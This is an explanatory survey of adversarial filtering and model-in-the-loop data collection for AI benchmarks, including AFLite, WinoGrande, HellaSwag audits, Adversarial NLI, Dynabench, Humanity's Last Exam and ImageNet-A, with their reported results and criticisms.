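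Paid workers wrote 77,000 questions in pairs of this kind, and other workers confirmed about 53,000 as valid. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 of these to fine-tune RoBERTa, which computed the representations, and then discarded those questions. They filtered the remaining 47,000 with 64 classifiers per round, each trained on 10,000 questions. Each round removed at most 500 questions, at a threshold of 0.75. AFLite kept 12,282 questions, or about 26%.

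People scored 94.0% on the filtered questions and RoBERTa scored 79.1%. On the original challenge, workers recruited by Sakaguchi and colleagues had scored 96.5%, and models had reached 90%. The models' drop of about 11 points can't be credited to the filter alone, because the new questions also had different writers and topics, and Sakaguchi and colleagues gave no accuracy for them before filtering.

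For more direct evidence, they reduced each question's representation to a single dimension and compared the questions whose answer was the first option with those whose answer was the second. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 2.53 before filtering and 0.12 afterward. Removing questions at random only lowered it to 2.51. However, AFLite had used those representations to decide what to remove, so a large drop was likely whether or not the cues were spurious.

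One removed pair concerns a monkey that loved to play with balls and ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as an artifact, since a model can match the positive word "loved" with the positive word "exciting". But it is also common sense that animals play with what excites them, and AFLite's score can't distinguish that knowledge from word matching.

### Tests on artificial data, SNLI and ImageNet

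Le Bras and colleagues first tried AFLite on artificial data, where they knew which cues were spurious. They arranged points in concentric rings, with the ring determining the label, so that no straight line could separate the classes. They then added features that revealed the label for 75% of the points. With the widest gap between rings, a linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7%, about chance, afterward. A model that could learn the rings fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. AFLite thus removed most of the benefit of the spurious cue and left the task solvable.

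On SNLI, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The smaller training set explains little of this, because RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random examples. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed some genuinely easy examples along with the artifacts.

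"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" also applied AFLite to ImageNet, using representations from the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 and stopping when 40% of the dataset remained. The retained pictures were more varied than the removed ones and included a butterfly's cocoon and birds in unusual poses. EfficientNet-B7 scored 84.4% on the original ImageNet, but 63.5% when trained and tested on the filtered pictures. When trained on a random 40% of the training pictures, it scored 78.8%.

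This filtered ImageNet follows a different rule from ImageNet-A, which kept only photographs that the filter models got wrong. AFLite removes examples that are easy for weak classifiers and keeps the rest. With a threshold of 0.75, it keeps an example that 70% of the linear classifiers get right, and a stronger model may classify that example easily. ResNet-50 scored 0% on ImageNet-A, whereas RoBERTa got most of the SNLI and WinoGrande examples right, even though its own representations had helped to select them. Most of the examples AFLite keeps are therefore ordinary ones without an obvious clue to the answer, rather than natural adversarial examples.

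Published definitions of adversarial filtering tend to cover only one of these rules. The definition in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) fits AFLite. Bowman and Dahl's definition in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) fits ImageNet-A, although they cite the AFLite paper as an example of the method.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

Bowman and Dahl agree that standard language tests had become too easy and were full of artifacts, but they object that filtering can remove questions about abilities the test should measure. For example, if the filter model already handles negation well, most questions about negation will disappear, and a later model that handles it badly will lose few points. A filtered test is built to be hard for current models, so its difficulty is not evidence that it covers the task.

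They also argue that filtering rewards models for being "different without being better". Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the other 10 become a new test. The model scores 0% on this test, while a second model that got a different 10 of the original questions wrong scores 100%. AFLite has a weaker version of this effect because it keeps many questions that the filter model can answer. Even so, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran AFLite with 18 different filter models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* and found that the ranking of the tested models depended on which filter model they used.

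Bowman and Dahl would rather have representative tests with better questions and more reliable labels, but these are expensive to build. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and they estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

One argument for filtering is that models trained on filtered data can do better on hard tests. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 filtered SNLI examples and tested it on HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words. Its accuracy on the three types of question in HANS was 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%, compared with 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% after training on all of SNLI. Training on a random subset of the same size gave lower accuracy than either. The benefit was smaller for images. EfficientNet-B7 scored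 10.4% on ImageNet-A after training on the filtered 40% of ImageNet, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of it.

These results concern training, though, and Bowman and Dahl's complaint is about tests. A filtered set could teach a model better habits and still be a poor measure of its ability. In WinoGrande, the filter seems to have removed something useful. RoBERTa did no better than chance on the filtered test when trained on the 9,248 training questions that AFLite kept. After Sakaguchi and colleagues restored about 31,000 removed questions to the training set, RoBERTa trained on 10,234 questions from this larger set scored 74.7% on the same test. The removed questions must have taught it something that helped with the kept ones, and it's hard to believe that all of this was artifact.

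Another defense, which concedes part of the objection, is to keep ordinary data alongside the adversarial data. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting examples that fool live models, recommends training models on a mix of the two and testing them on both. Testing on both protects against the loss of coverage because a model that is bad at negation would still do badly on the ordinary test. Zellers and colleagues had already proposed rebuilding each filtered test with stronger models once current ones solve it.

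### Recent audits of HellaSwag and WinoGrande

Researchers kept using HellaSwag and WinoGrande long after newer models had surpassed those used to filter them. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues extrapolated that reaching human accuracy on HellaSwag would take over 100,000 years of computing on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has since scored about 92% on it.

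That figure comes from *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, an audit by Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) that also indicates how models get such scores. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set and compared a sample of its judgments with people's. Gemini found utterly implausible wrong options in 85.1% of the questions. One such option recommends car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". Wrong options contained grammatical errors or typos in 68.6% of questions, while only 24.1% of right answers did. In 8.0% of questions, more than one option was correct.

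Chizhov and colleagues then deleted the context, as Zellers and colleagues had done with SWAG. On average, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored the context, since the same ending can look best with and without it. But Qwen 2.5 still got about 70% right without the context, well above the 25% expected from guessing. HellaSwag's filter had selected endings that were nonsense to people but convincing to BERT, so once models could recognize the nonsense, they often didn't need the context.

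WinoGrande did better on the same check. A version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 58.9% with the question and 49.8% without it. This is weak evidence that AFLite works, because the options are usually just two names or objects, which give a model almost nothing to guess from without the question. The audit also flagged grammatical problems in 39% of the questions.

In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) tested WinoGrande by rewording it. They found that 82 of the 1,267 validation questions didn't meet the requirements of a Winograd problem, and they paraphrased the rest so that the blank came at the end. Every model they tested did worse on the paraphrases. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%. Gevers and colleagues conclude that WinoGrande overstates how well models reason, and they found that memorized questions had little effect. Some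 of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because they compared the probabilities of the words after the blank on the original questions, but of the options themselves on the paraphrases.

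## How people write inputs against a live model

In model-in-the-loop collection, people write an input, see the model's prediction, and try something else if the prediction is right. The filters behind HellaSwag and WinoGrande ran after the writing was finished, so nobody could change a question in response to a model's answer. Workers in *Beat the Machine* searched for existing web pages instead of writing the text themselves.

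### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected three rounds of natural language inference examples, a dataset known as ANLI. The premises were passages of several sentences, and Mechanical Turk workers wrote the hypotheses. Each round went as follows:

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label: entailment, contradiction or neutral. The instructions call these "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither.
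2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the target label but might fool the model.
3. The model classifies the hypothesis, and the writer sees the probability it assigned to each label.
4. If the model chose the target label, the writer tries again with the same passage and label, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it chose another label, the writer explains why it may have gone wrong and moves on.
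5. Two other people check the label of each hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third breaks any tie.
6. The researchers train a new model on the collected examples and older data, and the next round starts against that model.

In one case, the passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, and the writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," which the model classified as an entailment. The first two checkers split between contradiction and neutral, and the third chose contradiction, so the example stayed.

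ANLI's test sets contain only errors that passed this check. Its training sets also include hypotheses that the model classified correctly, which nobody checked.

The first round used BERT, trained on SNLI and on MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text. The later rounds used several RoBERTa models trained from different random starting points, and a randomly chosen one answered each attempt. This made it harder for writers to exploit the peculiarities of a single model. The third round added passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages used in the first two.

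### What the error rates depend on

Nie and colleagues reported two error rates. The unverified error rate is the share of all hypotheses for which the model's label differed from the writer's target label. The verified error rate counts only those errors for which other people confirmed the target label.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified error rate | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
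| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average seconds per verified error | 199 | 355 | 284 |

The difference between the two rates is the share of hypotheses that appeared to fool the model but whose labels weren't confirmed. This share was 11.4% in the first round, 8.5% in the second and 8.9% in the third. The verified rate fell much more, so unconfirmed cases grew from 38% of the apparent errors to about half. Without the check, the model would have seemed to improve less than it did.

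The slight rise in the third round came from the new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, the verified rate fell again, to 6.9%, and writers needed 7.4 tries and 337 seconds on average.

Nie and colleagues treat a lower error rate as a sign of a better model, provided that the writers are equally good and the passages equally difficult. The writers matter because the verified error rate is the sum of wᵢpᵢ over all writers, where wᵢ is writer i's share of all the hypotheses and pᵢ is the fraction of that writer's hypotheses that are verified errors. If half the hypotheses come from people who produce verified errors 30% of the time and half from people who do so 5% of the time, the rate is 17.5%. If the weaker group writes three quarters of the hypotheses, the rate drops to about 11% with no change in the model.

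In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) had people write inputs against one unchanged model for 20 rounds. The rate at which people fooled the model stayed roughly level but varied between rounds. Wallace and colleagues attribute this variation to differences among the workers.

Other conditions changed between ANLI's rounds. Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the task got harder and paid a bonus for each verified error. Higher pay should have increased the error rate, so it can't explain the fall from 18.3% to 8.1%. Switching randomly among several models may have reduced the rate by making the feedback less useful. The limit on tries also doubled from five to ten after the first round, so the average number of tries is a poor comparison between rounds. The fall in the error rate is large enough that much of it probably reflects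 a better model, but the figures don't show how much.

Like the 27% in *Beat the Machine*, these percentages measure people's success at causing errors, not a model's failure rate. Each writer also stopped working on a passage once an attempt succeeded.

### Beat the AI and Dynabench

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) kept the writing task the same and varied the filter model. Workers wrote questions about a passage and highlighted the answer in it, as in SQuAD, a widely used reading test. They worked against three models trained on SQuAD. From weakest to strongest, these were BiDAF (which is older than BERT), BERT and RoBERTa.

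A model's answer can be partly right, so Bartolo and colleagues compared it with the writer's answer and counted the model as the winner if its F1 score was above 40%. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the writer's, and R is the share of the writer's words that appear in the model's. If the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", P is 2/3, R is 1, and F1 is 80%, so the model wins.

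On ordinary SQuAD questions, the three models averaged F1 scores of 77.5%, 90.3% and 93.6%. The writers beat them 59.4%, 47.1% and 44.0% of the time. RoBERTa fell short of a perfect score by less than a third as much as BiDAF did, but the writers' success rate was only about a quarter lower. So a model can become much better at ordinary questions and still be fairly easy for a determined writer to beat. These success rates aren't comparable with ANLI's, because the task was different, the workers had passed a training stage, and the successes were counted before other people checked the answers.

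The questions also became harder for people. At least one of three other workers reproduced the writer's answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, but only 83% of those written against RoBERTa. Some of the discarded questions may have been valid but too difficult.

Bartolo and colleagues then retrained each model on the same SQuAD data with a different random starting point. The original BERT had answered none of its questions exactly, because a question was kept only if BERT failed it. Retrained versions of BERT gave the exact answer to an average of 18.9% of the questions in the test portion. Some of the questions had therefore exposed a peculiarity of one training run, and Bartolo and colleagues suggested using several models in future, as ANLI did in its later rounds.

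*Dynabench* moved this kind of collection to a public website, where visitors can write against current models for several tasks. The site can also show which words most influenced a prediction, which gives writers more information than the probabilities alone. For a fourth round of ANLI, it used two models with different designs. For a task that classifies text as positive or negative, its developers compared having workers write from scratch with having them edit a sentence from a real review. Editing produced more varied language. They also gathered difficult sentences from existing text, and these are closer to natural adversarial examples in the strict sense.

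*Dynabench* acknowledges that writers might concentrate on one weakness for so long that later models forget how to handle earlier weaknesses, and it recommends testing models on every round, not only the latest. It also predicts that expert linguists will fool models much more often than ordinary workers do. An ANLI example also cost more to write and check, at about $1.00 compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the price should rise as models become harder to fool.

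### Training on the collected failures

ANLI's procedure assumes that training on a round's examples will repair the weaknesses that writers found, and it did repair some of them. The original BERT scored 0% on the first round's test set, because the set contained only its errors. After also training on that round's examples, it scored 44.2%. RoBERTa went from 19.3% to 44.3% on the second round's test set after training on that round, and from 20.4% to 44.4% on the third round's test set after training on all three rounds. Accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

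These gains are smaller than they look. The test sets have equal numbers of each label, so guessing would score 33%. RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second round and 44.4% on the third, but when Nie and colleagues trained it on the hypotheses without the passages, it still scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Much of what the model learned from the later rounds may therefore have been writers' habits like those Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI.

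Nie and colleagues conclude instead that the test sets are too hard for the model to make good use of the passages. They argue that the training data can't be poor, since RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored about 86% on MultiNLI. They also tried to limit the effect of writers' habits by taking some test examples from workers who wrote none of the training data. RoBERTa scored 49.7% on those examples and 53.7% on the whole test set. Using separate writers guards against individual quirks, but not against habits that most writers share, such as using negation for contradictions.

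Bartolo and colleagues found a clearer gain. After training on 10,000 questions written against it, BERT gave the exact answer to 37.4% of the test questions written the same way, about twice what retraining alone had achieved. But it scored 61.2% on the ordinary questions in SQuAD, compared with 69.4% after training on 10,000 SQuAD questions about the same passages. The loss was larger when the filter model was stronger, and it disappeared when the new questions were added to SQuAD's training data instead of replacing it.

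### Wallace's 20 rounds

ANLI stopped after three rounds. To see what would happen if collection went on much longer, Wallace and colleagues limited the task to ten passages from old books, so that a model could improve quickly between rounds. They also reduced the labels to two, entailed or not entailed.

Wallace and colleagues collected three datasets at the same time, each from a different group of workers. The first group wrote hypotheses without a model. The second wrote against a RoBERTa model that never changed. The third started with the same model, but the researchers retrained it after every round on everything that group had written so far. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, 550 in each of 20 rounds. After checking the labels, the researchers kept about 7,000 from each group, including hypotheses that the model had classified correctly.

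For the test, three of the authors and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same ten passages without using a model. Wallace and colleagues removed 21 on which too few workers chose the correct label. People labeled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

Hypotheses written without a model were the best training data in the first four rounds, but by the twentieth round, those written against the updated model were the best. A RoBERTa model trained on them scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than one trained on the hypotheses written without a model. One trained on hypotheses written against the unchanged model scored in between. The hypotheses written against the updated model were longer and more varied, and a classifier given only the hypotheses did worse on them, so they probably contained fewer artifacts. They cost about twice as much per example.

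The advantage carried over to a different model. ALBERT, a later relative of BERT, scored 85.8% after training on the hypotheses written against the updated RoBERTa, 84.6% with those written against the unchanged one, and 83.1% with those written without a model. But on text from two other datasets, MultiNLI and HANS (the overlapping-words test), all three kinds of training data gave about the same accuracy, and none improved on the model from before the experiment.

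### Kaushik's randomized study

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, found losses, unlike Wallace and colleagues, who found gains. They randomly assigned workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions without a model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. Each worker earned $0.75 for five questions, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so a worker who fooled the model every time doubled their pay. The 741 workers wrote more than 150,000 questions.

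Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If k of the five questions written against BERT about a passage had fooled it, the first set included those k questions. The second included k of the same five chosen at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third included k questions about that passage from people who wrote without a model. Comparing the second and third sets shows the effect of trying to fool a model, and comparing the first and second shows the effect of keeping only the questions that succeeded.

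Kaushik and colleagues tested the trained models on 12 existing datasets. BERT did significantly better on nine of them after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions, 30.3% after training on the random selection of adversarial ones, and 23.5% after training only on those that had fooled it.

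RoBERTa showed the same pattern with smaller losses. The table gives its percentage of exact answers on BioASQ, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), and the questions Bartolo and colleagues had collected against RoBERTa.

| RoBERTa's training questions | BioASQ | HotpotQA | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 35.6% | 46.5% | 21.9% |
| Random selection of those meant to fool BERT | 40.4% | 50.7% | 21.3% |
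| Written without a model | 41.3% | 52.0% | 12.8% |

Training on questions written to fool BERT helped models answer other adversarial questions, about equally whether or not the training questions had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding. On the two ordinary datasets, though, most of the loss came from discarding the unsuccessful questions. RoBERTa lost 0.9 points on BioASQ when the training questions came from people trying to fool BERT, and another 4.8 when only the successful questions were kept.

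The mix of questions may explain this. In samples of equal size, 148 of the questions written without a model began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" were also rarer. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about them less, and the filter removed many of the questions they did ask. A model trained on the remaining questions got less practice with some very common kinds of question. Bowman and Dahl object to this loss of coverage in tests, and here it appears in training data.

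Several differences between the experiments could explain the opposite results. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, and Wallace and colleagues also found that ordinary data was better in the first few rounds. Retraining the model after each round also gives writers a reason to look for new weaknesses instead of repeating what works. But by the end of Wallace's experiment, writers working against an unchanged model had also produced better training data than those working without a model, so retraining can't be the whole explanation.

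The choice of training examples probably mattered too. Wallace and colleagues started from a model already trained on several ordinary datasets, and they trained it on every confirmed hypothesis, including those the model had classified correctly. In Kaushik's study, training only on questions that had fooled the model gave the worst results. Adding the original 23,100 training questions raised BERT's BioASQ score from 23.5% to 31.7%, but combining those original questions with more ordinary ones gave a higher score, 38.8%.

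The experiments also used different test data. Wallace and colleagues found their gain on new hypotheses about the ten passages used in training, after collecting roughly 700 examples per passage. Kaushik and colleagues tested on questions from other sources, where even Wallace's 20 rounds had brought no improvement. Together, the results suggest that training on collected failures can remove many similar failures, especially when the collection is large and includes unsuccessful attempts to fool the model. They give little reason to expect fewer failures on unrelated inputs.

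### Humanity's Last Exam

By the mid-2020s, ordinary workers could no longer easily find questions that leading models got wrong, so the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI turned to academics to build Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmark had nearly 1,000 contributors and is described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author. The questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and about 41% are mathematics. One is about how many paired tendons a particular small bone in hummingbirds supports.

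Contributors tested each question on leading models before submitting it. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tried questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview, which couldn't process images. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the instructions encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.

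The system logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed on about 13,000 questions, which went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. After revision and review, 6,000 candidates remained. The organizers and experts then approved the final questions, of which 2,500 are public. They kept others private to check whether models do better on the public questions only because those have been published.

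At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four had been used to filter the questions, so their scores had to be low. The scores were above zero because a model can answer the same question differently on another run, and because the filter allowed for some correct guesses on multiple-choice questions. The developers warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

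When asked how sure they were, the launch models also typically overstated their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Selection accounts for part of this gap, though the developers treat it as a failure to recognize hard questions. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time, so its confidence is accurate. Someone who keeps only the questions it got wrong will find that its confidence on them is still 80%, while its accuracy is zero.

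Scores rose quickly after the release. The published paper lists 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, had replaced the exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond and listed the original among its legacy evaluations. HLE-Diamond is a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it, GPT-6 Astra 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively.

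The rise shows that most of these failures were temporary. Within two years of the exam's release, models could answer most of the questions in a version of the exam, which had been built from earlier models' mistakes. The size of the improvement is harder to state because HLE-Diamond is a different set of questions, so the 8% and 68% scores come from different tests. The comparison also favors the newer models, because the exam excluded nearly every question the launch models could answer. More than 80% of the 70,000 logged attempts never reached the reviewers, presumably in most cases because a model had answered correctly. If the exam had included them all, the launch models would have scored far higher and the improvement would have looked smaller.

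Publishing the questions may also have helped later models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI separately list models released after the exam, because their developers had access to the questions. The answers aren't fully reliable either, since experts dispute an estimated 15.4% of those in the public set.

The developers say that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would show expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research independently. A high score also doesn't rule out failures on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that even the best models don't answer simple questions consistently. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam looked for questions at the edge of their own expertise, so we can't infer much from a rising score about how often a model fails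 on the questions most people ask.

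## Whether the failures belong to one model or to many

Researchers can collect examples that one model gets wrong and test other models on them to see how many of the failures transfer, meaning that the other models also get those examples wrong. The low scores of the models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam don't show what kind of failure the filtering selected for.

A filter model's failure on an example has three possible explanations. The model may have a quirk, such as an accident of its training, in which case most other models will get the example right. Many models may share a blind spot, in which case other models will fail but people won't. Or the input may be intrinsically hard, like a photograph too dark to make out, in which case both models and people will fail. A wrong label produces much the same pattern as a hard input, because both models and people will disagree with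 the recorded answer.

Let A be the filter model and B another model. The transfer rate is P(B wrong | A wrong), the share of A's failures that B also gets wrong. The baseline is P(B wrong), B's failure rate on the whole candidate pool. If the models' errors are unrelated, the two rates are equal.

A high transfer rate doesn't prove that the models share a flaw. Suppose 10% of the pictures in a pool are so blurry that every model gets half of them wrong, and every model gets 2% of the rest wrong. Suppose also that the errors within each group are random. Each model's failure rate is then 6.8%, but 37% of one model's failures will transfer to any other. High transfer can therefore show that the failures aren't peculiar to one model, but people's answers are needed to tell whether the models share a blind spot or the pictures are simply hard.

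### The original ImageNet-A results

Hendrycks and colleagues compared scores on ImageNet-A with scores on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same 200 classes, where most classifiers score 90% or more. They didn't measure other models on the unfiltered pool. They trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, with the same design as the two filter models, and it scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, so the failures were not accidents of one training run. The filter had probably removed most such accidents by requiring both models to fail on every crop. *Beat the AI* required only a single failure, and retrained copies of BERT could answer some of its questions.

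Weaker classifiers did about as badly as the new ResNet-50. AlexNet scored 1.8%, SqueezeNet 1.1% and VGG-16 2.6%. Random guessing among the 200 classes would score 0.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt they would see this result, because examples that BERT got wrong in an earlier text dataset hadn't reliably caused errors in the weaker GPT-1.

They then tried various changes to the training and design of the classifier. These are some of the results.

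| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained from scratch | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained to resist small perturbations | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on Places365 | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained with CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Pre-training on Places365, a collection of pictures of scenes, didn't help, although a network that learns scenes first might pick up different features and so make different mistakes. CutMix, which pastes parts of training pictures into one another, was the best of seven ways of altering the training images or the features computed from them. Pre-training on ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million pictures, roughly ten times as many as the usual training set, added nine points.

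Changes to the network's design helped more. ResNet-152 has the same basic design as ResNet-50 but more layers. Res2Net-152 also has more layers, and it uses different building blocks. DeiT is a transformer, a different kind of network, and it still got more than 70% of the photographs wrong. Part of its advantage may come from training with Mixup, which blends pictures and had raised ResNet-50's score by about four points.

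Hendrycks and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. It scored below 2%, no better than before, and its top five guesses included the right class less than 5% of the time. If one or two simple habits had caused the failures, this training should have corrected some of them. But 80% of ImageNet-A is only about 30 photographs per class, which may be too few for a ResNet-50 to learn anything general.

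The unknown objects in ImageNet-O also caused failures in other models. A random ranking scores about 16.7% on that test, while SqueezeNet scored 15.3%, ResNet-152 18.0% and DeiT-base 24.8%. Better networks improved less at detecting unfamiliar objects than at recognizing difficult familiar ones.

### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined 204 classifiers on ImageNet-A and many other variations on ImageNet's test set. They wanted to separate a model's robustness from its general accuracy, since a better classifier will usually do better on a hard test too. For a model f, they defined effective robustness as

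ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is its accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one, and β gives the accuracy on the new test that is typical of standard models with the same ordinary accuracy. For example, if standard models that score 90% on the ordinary test usually score 78% on the new one, a model with scores of 90% and 80% has an effective robustness of two points.

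For standard models, a single line almost perfectly described the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2, a remake of the ImageNet test set. For ImageNet-A, the fit required two lines, which met at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet was associated with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

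A simple case produces the same bend. Suppose 100 pictures are ordered from easiest to hardest, and each model gets every picture right up to its own limit and the rest wrong. The filter model gets 90 right, so the filter keeps the other ten. A model that gets 85 of the 100 right scores 0% on the kept ten, and one that gets 95 right scores 50%. Above the filter model's limit, each extra percentage point on the full set adds ten points on the kept pictures.

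The real bend is similar enough to suggest that the same pictures were hard for most classifiers at the time. If ResNet-50's failures had been peculiar to it, weaker classifiers would have gotten many of those pictures right.

Taori and colleagues concluded that filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder test. On the unfiltered tests, models lost less accuracy at first, but later models were slow to recover it. On ImageNetV2, training on extra data reduced the loss from 8.6 points to 7.5 at best. On ImageNet-A, models only slightly better than ResNet-50 regained much of the accuracy it had lost. Taori and colleagues compare this with SWAG, which BERT largely solved two months after its publication, and suggest that filtering can create tests that are hard only for an existing class of models. That is compatible with a blind spot shared by models of about the same ability as the filter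 model.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best image models have since reached roughly the accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people, about 90%. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 89.0% for the large version of its own model, 84.3% for the large version of SigLIP 2, and 90.2% for CoCa, which learned partly from a private Google dataset. Like CLIP, these models learned from pictures paired with text, and they classify a photograph by comparing it with the written names of the classes, so they didn't have to train on ImageNet's labels for this test.

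*DINOv3* (2025) reports ImageNet-A scores for models whose outputs feed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet. A 22-billion-parameter network that learned from billions of labeled pictures scored 83.8%. DINOv3, which learned from images alone, scored higher than SigLIP 2 and slightly lower than Perception Encoder, both of which learned from images paired with text. High scores therefore don't depend on learning from text.

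Small differences in ordinary accuracy still go with large ones on ImageNet-A. The base version of Perception Encoder scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 62.4% on ImageNet-A, while the large version scored 83.5% and 89.0%. A gain of five points on the ordinary test thus came with a gain of almost 27 on the filtered one. (The large version's higher score on ImageNet-A isn't a paradox, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes to choose from and ImageNet-A has 200.)

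Some recent models still do badly on ImageNet-A. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* tested versions of CLIP that were trained further to resist small perturbations. These versions scored 34.2%, lower than standard CLIP, although their scores on ordinary ImageNet were comparable. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen a similar but much smaller effect with ResNet-50. Training models to resist alterations to images evidently doesn't help them with hard unaltered images, and may even make them worse at classifying those.

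Most of ImageNet-A was therefore not intrinsically hard. ResNet-50 and its contemporaries shared blind spots that later models mostly don't have. This doesn't show that the later models have fewer blind spots of their own, because nobody selected the photographs by testing which ones those models get wrong.

### Shortcuts that CLIP learned

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, argue that tests like ImageNet-A overstate CLIP's robustness. Researchers built these tests to expose shortcuts that classifiers learn from ImageNet. CLIP models learn from much larger collections of pictures and text from the web, so they may have avoided ImageNet's shortcuts and picked up others. Wang and colleagues add that earlier research found some of the standard robustness tests in CLIP's training data, which would also raise its scores.

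The CounterAnimal test set was built to look for CLIP's own shortcuts. It draws on 300 to 800 recent iNaturalist photographs for each of a number of ImageNet animal classes, with unclear photographs removed and each background labeled by hand as snow, grass, water and so on. It includes only the classes for which one CLIP model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. In each class, the easy group contains the photographs with the background on which CLIP did best, and the hard group contains those with the background on which it did worst. CLIP recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

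The final set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. Not all the hard ones are natural adversarial examples in the strict sense, because the filter selected whole groups of photographs, including some that CLIP got right. The table gives the accuracy of the filter model and four other CLIP models.

| CLIP model | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
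| Filter model (ViT-B/32, trained on LAION-400M) | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| Same network design, OpenAI's data | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
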